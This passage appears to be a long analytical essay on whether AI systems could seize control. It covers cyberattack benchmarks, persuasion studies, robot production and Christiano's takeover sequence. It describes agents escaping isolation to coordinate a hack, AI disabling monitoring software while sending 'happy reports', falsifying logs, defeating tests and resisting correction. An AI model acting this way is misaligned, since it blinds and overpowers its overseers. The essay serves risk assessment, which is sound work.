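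According to BetaKit (2026), Christiano claims that, if progress since 2018 is any guide, the world could have billions of AI systems in four years that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. Growth from a million systems to a billion in four years would be about 5.6-fold a year, much slower than the 25-fold annual growth in AI research effort that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers possible. His claim about the number of systems is more plausible than his claim that they would outperform people at everything, which is subject to the same doubts about how well AI does real work as premises 1 and 2.

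A million copies of an AI system would be less effective than a million independent people, because the copies would share the same blind spots and run on computers owned by someone else. Thinking faster would also help only so much. A system running at 30 times human speed could do a month of thinking in a day, but truck convoys would still take as long to arrive and cell cultures as long to grow.

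### Coordination among copies

Human conspiracies often fail because members want different things, lose their nerve or inform on one another. Copies of one AI model start with the same training, so if one copy is inclined to join a plot, others in the same position may well be too. They can also exchange long messages in seconds.

The best measured case of coordination between AI agents is the Hugging Face hack. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack and that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Most people expected far less coordination from systems that were supposed to be isolated. But about 500 agents did not join, which is a reason to doubt that copies always act alike. The agents also worked together for days inside a few computer systems, and it would be much harder to coordinate for months across several companies while other AI systems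 watched for it.

Some people, such as the commentator Prakash Narayanan, expect competition to prevent a takeover. He told the podcast host Liron Shapira, in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, that AI has many competing players and somebody has to pay for every data centre, so no single AI can take control of the future. He believes this even though he expects recursive self-improvement within a year.

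Rivalry between AI systems would protect people only if the rivals did not combine. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that they might ally even if their goals differed. Two systems that both expected people to retrain them would have a common interest in preventing it, and could decide later how to divide what they gained. People could also make offers, and might persuade one system to expose another. There is very little evidence about the systems' goals or whether they would trust each other, and both would affect which side could make the more credible promises. Narayanan's estimate that the chance of doom by 2050 is "literally zero" needs much more support than competition between AI systems provides.

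### Computer intrusion

Software contains mistakes that let outsiders do things its owners never intended. An AI system that found and exploited these mistakes faster than defenders fixed them could steal information, disrupt services and take over computers to run more copies of itself. Having those computers would make it depend less on its developer.

The UK AI Security Institute tests this ability on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise completely. It estimates that a human expert would need around two working days to finish them. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compares models released over 18 months, each with the same limit on the amount of text it could use. GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. In April 2026 the institute reported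 that Claude Mythos Preview, with a higher limit, was the first model to finish all 32 steps, in three of its ten attempts.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Three successes in ten attempts are therefore good evidence that AI can break into a weakly defended company, but not that it could break into a defence ministry. Models have improved since April. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" cyber level, the highest in its safety framework.

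Even for a state, breaking into a country's networks is far from enough to rule it. In December 2015, hackers whom Western governments have linked to Russia cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand. The 2017 NotPetya attack caused about $10 billion in damage, by the White House's estimate, but no government fell. An AI system could attack many more targets at once than the people behind these operations did, and could keep attacking while engineers made repairs, but disabling an army's computers would not by itself give the system command of the soldiers.

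### Persuasion and political influence

AI could get people to help it by persuading them, paying them or serving their interests. It can talk with each person separately, adapt its arguments and draw on far more facts than any campaigner remembers.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are a better test of persuasion than asking whether someone's opinion has changed. An earlier study by Hackenburg and others, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, and the changes that made them more persuasive tended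 to make those claims less accurate.

The participants in these experiments had agreed to listen. Voters in an election hear from both sides, forget much of what they hear and often vote out of loyalty. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, and their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact on Americans' choice of candidate was zero. Tripling an effect of zero would not change it. AI might do better than ordinary campaigns, especially with people who talk to it every day and trust it, but results from paid volunteers cannot show by how much.

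A takeover may not require persuading the public. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that military coups work as coordination games. Most officers want to end up on the winning side, so the plotters try above all to make everyone believe they have already won, which is why they rush to capture the broadcasting station. An AI system that could forge orders and interrupt communications might create that belief more easily than human plotters with a radio station.

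Christiano has a similar concern about confusion. Gibbs quotes him as saying that an AI working against a company or a government could "recruit human allies". If a government then tried to shut it down, some of those allies might sincerely think they were resisting an abuse of power. No experiment has measured whether AI can recruit allies in this way. The donation experiments show that it can get individuals to act, but recruiting a general would mean persuading a well-informed person to take an enormous risk, probably over many conversations and with other people advising against it.

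### New weapons

AI could help design new weapons or help people make known ones. Biological weapons get the most attention because a pathogen can spread by itself, so a small group might do damage that would otherwise require an army.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) reports the only randomised trial of whether language models help novices do this kind of laboratory work. The trial assigned 153 people with little experience to do tasks modelled on a virology workflow, using either language models and the internet or the internet alone. About four people (5.2%) in the group with models completed the core sequence, compared with about five (6.6%) in the other group. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely,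 with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial was therefore too small to rule out substantial help.

This result matters for takeover because an AI system without robots would need people to do physical work for it, and the trial tested how well AI instructions work in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, they worked poorly. But the models tested are now more than a year old, and an AI system seeking helpers could choose people with more experience than beginners. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) says that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

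Even a weapon that worked as intended might not give an AI system control. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people within a few years, but most European kingdoms survived. A weapon that caused mass death would also kill the people who run power stations and make chips, on whom AI still depends. An AI system could gain more by threatening to use such a weapon than by using it, as nuclear states do. But a threat works only if the government being threatened believes it and thinks that complying will make the government safer.

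### Christiano's account of a takeover

In his second Hinton Lecture, on 10 November 2026, Christiano gave the fullest current statement of the case, covering AI's advantages in hacking, politics and persuasion, new weapons, and drones and robots. He also gave evidence that the systems people might face soon will be much more capable than today's. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he cited a Center for AI Safety test of freelance jobs that take about ten hours. A year earlier, AI had done fewer than 2% of them acceptably, and by his account it now does about 40%.

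El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) describes a sequence in which AI systems take over one company, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies. Each gain makes the next easier, until the process displaces humanity altogether. Along the way, the systems would try to reduce human interference. Christiano said they would prefer that people were distracted and that everything people relied on had already been hacked.

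In this account, the systems need only enough power at each stage to defeat whoever opposes them. At first that might be one company's security team, so they could start without a decisive strategic advantage. Delay and secrecy could help them more than any weapon, because governments would unite against them only later, if at all, and by then the systems would have more computers, money and allies.

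But AI systems would have to gain computing power faster than people respond. Suppose they begin with 0.1% of the world's AI computing power and need half of it, which takes about nine doublings. If each doubling took a month, governments would have nine months to notice missing computers and unexplained bills, but if each took two days, they would have less than three weeks. Nobody has measured this rate, and growth would probably slow as the thefts became harder to hide. The early steps in Christiano's sequence resemble things AI has done in tests, but nothing yet observed resembles AI taking over one company after another.

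Mowshowitz thinks many people's views depend on whether an incident could snowball, and suspects that most of them do not believe it could. He finds it plausible but lists several things that might prevent it. For example, people might notice before the damage became irreversible, or the AI might decline to continue because of the risk.

In a 2023 talk, Christiano described a future in which AI already ran factories, warehouses and data centres, wrote most code, made most trades, would fight any war, and did most of the monitoring of other AI systems. He thought that if all of these systems wanted to disempower humanity at that point, they would quite likely succeed, even in his optimistic futures. He also concluded that "we'd probably be OK" if every system trained with deep learning turned against people at once in 2023.

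In that version, businesses and governments slowly and publicly hand AI the means of control. The new version leaves much less time. In October 2026, Christiano said there was a real chance that within six to 18 months it would be "very hard for humanity to prevail" against AI systems that fought openly for control, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. He told Patel there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow, and argued that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre might be too capable for people to control.

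The 2023 claim requires less of the AI, because people provide the infrastructure. The October claim requires an intelligence explosion, which the evidence on premise 2 leaves uncertain, and requires abilities learned in a data centre to work on governments and armies at the first or second attempt. It is therefore much harder to support with present measurements. It also applies only if the systems fight for control, so it gives no probability that they would.

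### Whether long-range strategy rewards intelligence

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that extra intelligence would give AI little advantage in long-term strategy, where an advantage would matter most. AI can far surpass people at tasks with short horizons and quick feedback, because it can practise and correct its mistakes. Strategy over years, they argue, depends so much on unpredictable events that additional intelligence soon stops helping.

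They observe that successful chief executives and political leaders tend to be cleverer than average but are rarely the cleverest people in their societies. If strategic ability kept rising with intelligence, we would expect more of the best mathematicians to run countries. This evidence is suggestive but limited, because mathematicians may not want to run countries and nobody has observed a leader whose intelligence is far beyond the human range.

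Barak and Edelman add that people can use AI for short-range work. A general whose AI reads satellite images, writes code and plans supply routes has most of the benefits of superhuman skill without handing over command. An AI system trying to outmanoeuvre this general would be better only at long-range strategy, where they think greater skill gives little advantage.

One reply is that short-range advantages can add up. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Carl Shulman compared takeover with chess, in which a great player first builds a better position and later uses it to capture pieces. An observer can see who is likely to win without predicting the exact moves. Shulman thought one could assess hacking, control of robots and bargaining with human factions in the same way, without knowing which security flaw an AI would exploit.

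A slight advantage can add up over many contests. Suppose two sides compete in a series of equally important contests, and one side has a 55% chance of winning each. Its chance of winning the majority is about 63% over 11 contests, 84% over 101 and more than 99.9% over 1,001. A system that did slightly better at negotiating contracts, finding flaws in software and choosing investments could therefore end up far ahead, even without a long-range plan.

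The calculation assumes that the contests are independent and equally important. But politics and war are often decided by a few large events, and the losing side can change its methods, form an alliance or ban its opponent from competing. A single government decision to cut off electricity could outweigh a thousand lost contracts. The reply therefore works best for economic competition, where people may let small losses continue for years.

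A different weakness of Barak and Edelman's point about tools is that it assumes the tools serve the general. In Christiano's 2023 scenario, the AI systems that read the images and plan the supply routes belong to the opposition. People would then lose their short-range help when they most needed it. The objection is therefore good if one AI strategist faces people whose own AI remains loyal, but weak if many systems fail together. It is also less relevant to a takeover that lasts days or weeks, which would hardly depend on long-range strategy.

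### The analogy with Cortés and Pizarro

Kokotajlo argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that AI might not need an overwhelming advantage to take power, because small groups of people have conquered much larger societies with a modest one. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal with forces that were tiny compared with the states around them. Kokotajlo attributes their success to better technology and experience, and to skill at exploiting local divisions.

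Disease accounts for much of the Spanish success. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in the summer of 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox reached the city that autumn and killed a large part of its population, including the new emperor, while most of the Spaniards were immune. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir before Pizarro arrived. The war over the succession had only just ended when Pizarro captured the winner.

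Albuquerque's campaigns are the best test of what an invader could do without help from disease, since the peoples around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, but failed at Aden in 1513. Portugal gained ports and power over shipping, while the large states of the Indian interior survived. This suggests that a lead in ships, guns and daring was enough to seize valuable positions and collect tolls, but not to rule everyone.

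AI would be even less vulnerable to disease than the Spaniards were, because no pathogen can infect it. But it could not count on an epidemic arriving at the right moment, so it would have to cause one. The laboratory evidence is relevant to whether it could.

Local allies mattered at least as much. At the final siege of the Aztec capital, Cortés had fewer than 1,000 Spaniards and many tens of thousands of allied soldiers, above all from Tlaxcala, a state that had long fought the Aztecs. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons for joining and may have thought they were using the Spaniards. The role of local allies is the part of the analogy that applies best to AI. Governments, companies and political movements have bitter enemies too, and some of them would accept help from an AI system without asking what it wanted in return. But the conquest of Mexico was also largely a war among Mexicans, so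 it's weak evidence that a few hundred outsiders could have done it alone.

The famous conquests are also a biased sample. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into the interior of Florida with much the same weapons as Cortés, and only four members of the expedition reached Mexico. He found no wealthy empire whose ruler he could capture and whose tribute system he could take over. Modern states are more like the Aztec and Inca empires because they concentrate authority, and they increasingly exercise it through computers.

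People also know far more about AI than the Aztecs knew about Spain. They build it, can run thousands of tests on a copy, and can read much of what its agents write to one another. AI systems run in buildings that people can find and reach, while no Aztec army could cross the ocean to Spain. After the fighting, the Spaniards could live on the maize and labour of the people they had defeated, but AI would need electricity, spare parts and new chips.

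## Whether AI could run the physical economy without people

Even an AI system that had defeated every army would need people to keep its computers running. Technicians replace failed parts in data centres, engineers keep electricity grids stable, and miners, drivers and factory workers supply both. Self-sufficiency is the ability of AI systems to run, repair and expand their hardware without human labour, and no present system comes close to it. Premise 3 is that AI could hold the means of control as well as obtain them, so it matters whether AI could hold them while it still depended on human workers.

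An AI system that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive, at least if its goals will take longer to achieve than its hardware will last. It is also vulnerable if they refuse to work for it. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. A general strike shut off the city's electricity, water and trains, senior officials refused to carry out Kapp's orders, and he gave up after four days.

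AI's need for human workers wouldn't protect everyone, because AI that needed power engineers and lorry drivers, and farmers to feed them, could still manage without most of the eight billion people alive. Refusal also works only if enough essential workers refuse at the same time, and for that they have to know who is in control, as Berliners did when they went on strike against the Kapp Putsch in 1920 and could see its soldiers.

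### What AI would have to replace

Losing some kinds of human work would affect AI within hours, while losing others would affect it only after years. The times below are rough estimates for AI that runs in large data centres.

| What AI needs | How long it could go without | Why people are hard to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | A day or two, on diesel generators | The work is spread over countless sites, from gas wells to fallen power lines |
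| Repairs and cooling | Days to months | Faults vary, and the equipment suits human hands |
| Fuel, materials and transport | Weeks to months, on existing stocks | Mines, ports and roads are unpredictable places |
| New chips | Years | The work is extremely precise and relies on thousands of specialised suppliers |

Chip factories are the last thing an AI system would need, because old chips keep working. If 10% of its remaining chips failed each year and it could not replace any, half would still work after about six and a half years. Until then it could keep running without a chip factory, although it could not grow.

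Chipmaking is probably the hardest part of the supply chain to replace. A factory builds chips layer by layer on a thin silicon wafer. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, etch away part of the surface and deposit new material. An advanced chip goes through more than 1,000 steps over about three months. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that can project patterns with it. Each machine has about 100,000 parts, including mirrors that only Zeiss, in Germany, makes to the necessary standard.

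Automated vehicles already carry wafers around modern chip factories, so AI would need few people on the production line. It would still need people to repair machines, find out why a batch had failed, and make the chemicals and spare parts that other companies supply. To do without people, AI would need robots at all those suppliers as well as in the chip factories, or a way of making chips that relied on fewer suppliers.

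AI could also use less advanced chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, did not use extreme ultraviolet light to make the ones on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. AI that used chips of that generation could do without the ASML machines that are hardest to build, but it would need more electricity for the same work. It would still need clean rooms, older projection machines and very pure materials.

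Robot bodies are easier to make than the chips that control them. Makers of precision gears for robot joints work to tolerances of micrometres, not nanometres, and need no clean rooms (Denain and Rivière, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, 2026). AI might therefore be able to build the bodies without human help years before it could build the chips.

### How many robots there are

Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026). The number had grown by 9% in a year and would double about every eight years at that rate. China's stock doubled within three years, according to IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). Most industrial robots are arms that repeat a programmed movement in one place, so they could not go out and repair a power line.

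Humanoid robots could in principle use the tools, stairs and vehicles that people use. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 of them in 2025. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports Counterpoint Research's count of more than 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of 2026. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives a rival firm's count of 19,100 for the first half of 2026, which was 3.7 times the figure for the same months of 2025. At that rate, shipments double roughly every six months.

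Few of these robots do the kind of work AI would need. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of the year. It shows that 33.6% of the robots went to entertainment, 27% to research and the production of training data, and 19% to guiding visitors. Only 12.8% went to manufacturing and 4.9% to logistics, together about 3,900 robots. The total also includes robots on wheels, which the manufacturer Unitree does not count as humanoids. The rival firm puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70% of shipments, but "commercial" may well cover robots that greet customers.

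### From tens of thousands to a billion

If the number of robots doubles at a steady rate, the calculation works as it did for time horizons. Going from 54,000 humanoids to ten million takes between seven and eight doublings, and going from 54,000 to a billion takes about 14. The dates below are measured from the end of September 2026.

| Doubling time | Ten million humanoids | One billion humanoids |
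|---|---|---|
| One year | 7.5 years (spring 2034) | 14 years (late 2040) |
| Six months | 3.8 years (mid-2030) | 7 years (late 2033) |
| Four months | 2.5 years (spring 2029) | 4.7 years (mid-2031) |

The starting number matters little, since beginning with only 20,000 usable robots would add about one and a half doublings. The target matters much more, and nobody knows what it should be. A billion robots working day and night could do more than the world's entire workforce does now, but AI that had only itself to maintain would need no shops, schools or hospitals. If ten million robots could run its power stations, mines and factories, it would need six or seven fewer doublings.

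The arithmetic also holds only if the robots can do the work. Today's robots cannot, though better software might make some of them useful without new bodies.

Fast doubling is also easier from a small base. Denain and Rivière call the current growth of humanoids "probably anomalous", because most buyers want them for research or marketing. They asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand became almost unlimited. Precision gears, called reducers, would run short first, because current supply is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. New factories take six to nine months to build in China even in a hurry, and often more than two years in the West. They think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible.

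If output reached 10 million a year at that point and then doubled annually, the total number made would come close to a billion by the end of 2036. If output reached only 2 million a year, the total would reach that level in 2039. Both dates depend on a breakthrough in robotics within about a year. Without one, growth could be far slower, and the firm behind WAM's figures expects shipments of only half a million a year by 2030.

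Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, and their analysis largely leaves out robots that build robots. Anyone who expects AI to become self-sufficient within ten years is relying on such robots.

### The industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe a loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect it to start later than the loop in AI research and to run more slowly at first, because a developer can copy a new model at once but has to manufacture every robot.

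In the first stage Davidson and Hadshar describe, people still do the physical work and AI directs them. A worker might wear a camera and a microphone and get instructions suited to their current task. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better-directed workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and people moving from office jobs to manual work would double it again, which they round to a tenfold increase. This stage makes AI more productive but not independent, because AI needs more manual workers than before.

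Robots take over the physical work in the second stage. To estimate how fast they could multiply, Davidson and Hadshar compare what American manufacturing produces in a year with the value of its buildings and machines. The ratio is about one half, so if all the output were new factories and equipment, capital would double in around two years. They think AI management could cut this to a year or less. A second method assumes a robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. The cost of building new factories quickly lengthens that to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour might shorten it again.

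The note's main text says the first doublings would take about a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years". The note describes itself as rough and expresses only limited confidence in its methods.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build almost anything. Davidson and Hadshar use living things to estimate how short the doubling time could eventually become. They put the limit at days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

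Between the first doublings and that limit, robots would get cheaper as manufacturers made more of them. Davidson and Hadshar expect the stock of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings of the stock, and the first doubling took a year, the 14 doublings to a billion would take a little under six years, compared with 14 years at a constant growth rate. If the first doubling took three years, all 14 would take about 17 years. The early doublings account for most of the time, and they are the ones that current evidence can help estimate.

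Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to set the final limit, because raw materials have substitutes. Before then, they mainly worry that some other kind of capital, such as factories or infrastructure, might get cheaper much more slowly than robots. Chip factories are an obvious candidate.

A more detailed calculation gives similar speeds. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses official tables of what 402 American industries buy from one another. He finds that a fully automated economy could double its output about every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. But starting from today's economy, overall production in his model takes several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation takes about four, though the number of robots reaches tens of millions within a few years.

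Binder does not think that a few tasks AI can't do would hold growth back much. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone else would be free to do that task. This is a good argument about growth, but it doesn't show that AI could be self-sufficient. An economy 20 times as large that needed people for one task in 20 would still stop if they refused to do it. AI might therefore be enormously rich and productive for years before it could do without human workers.

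### Getting people to do the work

AI may not need robots if people will do the work for it. Most people who keep AI running today work for wages, often on instructions from someone they have never met. A technician who replaces a failed disk on a work order does not ask what the computer is used for. An AI system that had quietly taken over a company could leave its payroll, suppliers and work orders unchanged.

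In Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), Shulman describes how such an arrangement could begin. In his account, the decisive step is an AI system hacking the servers that run the software used to train, monitor and restrict AI. The system could switch off those controls while people went on receiving "happy reports". Governments and companies would then build up AI, robots and automated armies, partly for the benefits and partly because they feared falling behind their rivals. They would supply the labour and money for equipment that AI later used against them.

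Once AI no longer has to hide, it might offer technology and other advantages to countries that worked with it, and threaten others with biological weapons. Shulman suggests judging its chances by assuming it would bargain at least as well as effective human politicians.

Rulers with few people of their own have often relied on the people they governed. This can sustain a government for a long time, but the government can fall if they stop cooperating. Around 1900, about 1,000 mostly British officers of the Indian Civil Service administered nearly 300 million people. They relied on Indian clerks, police, soldiers and princes, many of whom had something to gain from British rule. But the officers also had an army behind them, and their successors had to leave in 1947 after decades of growing Indian non-cooperation.

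How well paying, persuading or threatening people would work depends on the job. A frightened driver can still deliver coal, but forced labour would be much riskier in a chip factory, where small mistakes are expensive and sabotage may look like an accident. In 2019, a faulty batch of one chemical ruined so many wafers at TSMC that the company lost about $550 million in sales for the quarter. An AI system would do better to pay such workers well and give them no reason to suspect anything.

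*AI 2027* describes a takeover that relies first on human help and then on robots. In its "race" ending, the government trusts the leading American AI, which is misaligned, because it is useful and China has a comparable system. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI directs the building of robot factories, at first with human workers. People grow rich and mostly approve. By 2030 robots have filled the zones, and AI, which no longer needs people, kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

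Rivalry between states is the most believable part of this scenario. Binder, who is not writing about takeover, also argues that a ban on robots would be very hard to maintain, because any country that allowed them would be vastly richer within a few years. The speed is much less believable. The scenario allows only about two years between the first zones and an economy that can run without people, while Denain and Rivière would expect manufacturers to spend much of the first year building factories. Superintelligent management would help, but chip production and all its suppliers would also have to keep up.

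AI could also take over robots that people had bought for other purposes. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, warn that a single software update may be enough to put millions of them under an attacker's control. Their example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach in which hijacked vehicles and drones carry explosives to fuel tanks and block the roads. They add that if robots had taken over repair work, few trained people might be left to fix the damage. Human labour would become less of a safeguard each year as robots replaced it, even if no robot had ever disobeyed.

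### What extinction would require

In 2025, RAND, an American research organisation, examined the most extreme outcome, human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then looked for such a scenario involving nuclear war, disease or climate change. They asked only whether AI could kill every human, not whether it would try, and excluded catastrophes that left survivors.

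If AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably still survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. Disease is a more plausible cause of extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, far more than the few thousand that humanity might need to recover, but a combination of pathogens could perhaps kill almost everyone. AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, but a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

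Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for AI to cause human extinction. AI would need to have that goal, control the physical systems involved, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to keep operating without people. It would need this self-sufficiency because the first attack would leave survivors, and AI would have to kill them after the society that maintained its hardware had collapsed.

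Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that AI could take control first and then take its time. It could order some people to make weapons, perhaps for an invented reason, or set one part of the population against another. This is a fair criticism of treating extinction as a single campaign that AI must win in secret. But AI would have to stay in control throughout, and it would have to spare any human workers it still needed. The RAND study is therefore better evidence that extinction would come late than that people would keep control.

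### Which kinds of control need robots

AI would need hardly any robots to rule through human institutions. If officials carried out its decisions, companies paid its bills and engineers ran its power stations, it could make major decisions and get its way when people objected. This would amount to effective control only if people could no longer realistically organise a refusal large enough to stop it. An AI system could make such a refusal harder to organise, without using robots, by concealing its role, paying essential workers well and turning groups against one another.

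Ruling by force would take more machines, but not necessarily humanoids. Denain and Rivière estimate that about 16 million drones were produced in 2025 and think 100 to 200 million a year is achievable by the end of 2030 if demand surges. Armed drones could break up a strike or threaten its leaders, but they could not do the strikers' jobs. An AI system that relied on drones would still have to get enough people back to work before its fuel and spare parts ran out.

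AI would need a fully self-sufficient physical economy only if its control had to survive everyone refusing to work for it, or everyone dying. Full self-sufficiency looks very unlikely by the end of 2031, because capable robots do not yet exist and the first rounds of factory building are slow. It is possible by 2036, but robots would have to become capable within the next few years, increase in number much faster than industrial robots ever have, and take over the chip supply chain. If AI gains effective control by then, people will most likely still be running its power stations and chip factories when it does.

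## Whether AI systems would try to take control

An AI system able to overpower governments might never try to. Premise 4 allows for people handing over control voluntarily, but a takeover requires systems that try to gain it. There are two arguments that some would try, one based on what helps a system achieve goals in general and the other on what training rewards.

### Power as a means to other goals

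In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argued that certain intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. Whether a system wants to cure a disease or fill a warehouse, it will usually do better if it keeps running, has more money and computing power, and nobody changes its goal. The name for this claim is instrumental convergence. An argument from it to an attempted takeover needs several further steps:

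- The system plans, and its goals reach far enough into the future for extra power to pay off.
- More power would help with those goals, and the system understands this.
- It expects to do better by trying to take control than by cooperating.
- Nothing else it cares about, such as people's right to decide, outweighs the gain.

The claim that power helps agents achieve their goals has mathematical support. As *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes, Alex Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for agents trained by reinforcement learning, most reward functions make it optimal to keep many options open. Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the best one for its goal, there is a 90% chance that staying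 on is the better choice.

But the proof counts possible goals, and developers do not pick goals at random. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, yet language models rarely write gibberish because training selects strongly against it. The proof does not show whether training would select against dangerous goals just as strongly or favour them.

Whether an attempt is worthwhile also depends on the odds. Let *W* be the value of gaining control by the system's own standards, *C* the value of cooperating and *F* the value of trying and failing. A system that maximises what it expects to get will try if its chance of success *p* satisfies

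*p* > (*C* − *F*) / (*W* − *F*)

Suppose an AI system values a successful takeover (*W*) at 100 and a failed one (*F*) at 0. If it values cooperating at 90, it would need a better than 90% chance of success to attempt a takeover. If it values cooperating at only 10, it would make the attempt at any chance above 10%.

This is a good reason to think that convergence may produce only modest power-seeking, as Bales also guesses. An agent writing a report can use extra computing time but has no use for an army. A system that already achieves most of its goal also has a lot to lose by trying to take control. However, this protection weakens as systems become more capable and so more likely to succeed. At a 99% chance of success, even the system that gets 90 by cooperating would try to take control, unless it cared about something besides its goal.

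### What training rewards

The reward argument makes a more specific prediction about which goals AI systems will have. Christiano set it out in his 2023 talk, roughly as follows:

- As AI takes on work that people understand less well, developers rely more on measuring results and rewarding good ones.
- Training strengthens whatever scores well, including behaviour that only makes the results look good.
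- A model trained this way may come to choose its actions by the score it expects them to earn.
- For a sufficiently capable model, the surest way to a high score may be to control the measurements.
- People could still correct the score later, so securing it means stopping them.

Christiano described a range of ways to corrupt a measurement. A model could flatter the person grading it, write code that defeats the tests, or falsify the logs. In the extreme case, AI systems together disempower humanity, and nobody can lower the score afterwards. He thought people might never see models move steadily from the mild forms to the extreme one, because intermediate attempts get caught and penalised. A penalised model might learn to behave well or to misbehave only where nobody would notice, and he did not know which was more likely.

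The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a model rewarded in training will desire reward. Evolution favoured people who had children, but many people use contraception, because evolution gave them desires that used to lead to children. Similarly, a model with a long history of high scores might have some other goal, or only a habit of finishing tasks.

Even a model that did want high scores might not try to take over. Mowshowitz points out that an AI could get its reward and then not care about any further control. A student who breaks into the school office to change a mark does not need to run the school. The agent Cohen describes is different because it maximises long-term reward, so it has a reason to prevent any future correction, which would reduce that reward.

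Cohen lists several ways to train agents without that incentive. Developers could make them pessimistic about the unfamiliar, have them imitate people, or train them to pursue only near-term outcomes. He says these solutions appear to unavoidably make a system less capable. A company that adopted them could fall behind one that did not.

Someone in Christiano's audience suggested a different remedy, an agent that is unsure what people really want and treats their ratings as evidence of what they want. The questioner's reasoning was that such an agent would gain nothing by faking the ratings. Christiano replied that this depends on the agent's starting assumptions and how it interprets the evidence. He added that if the problem was real, clear experimental evidence of it would probably appear in advance.

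### The Hugging Face incident

Some of that evidence came from an accident in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs it from about 1,300 agent transcripts and the messages the agents exchanged.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the specified flaw cannot be used to do this. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but on 8 July an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages in a system that supplied software to all of them. About 1,200 agents eventually used it as a message board.

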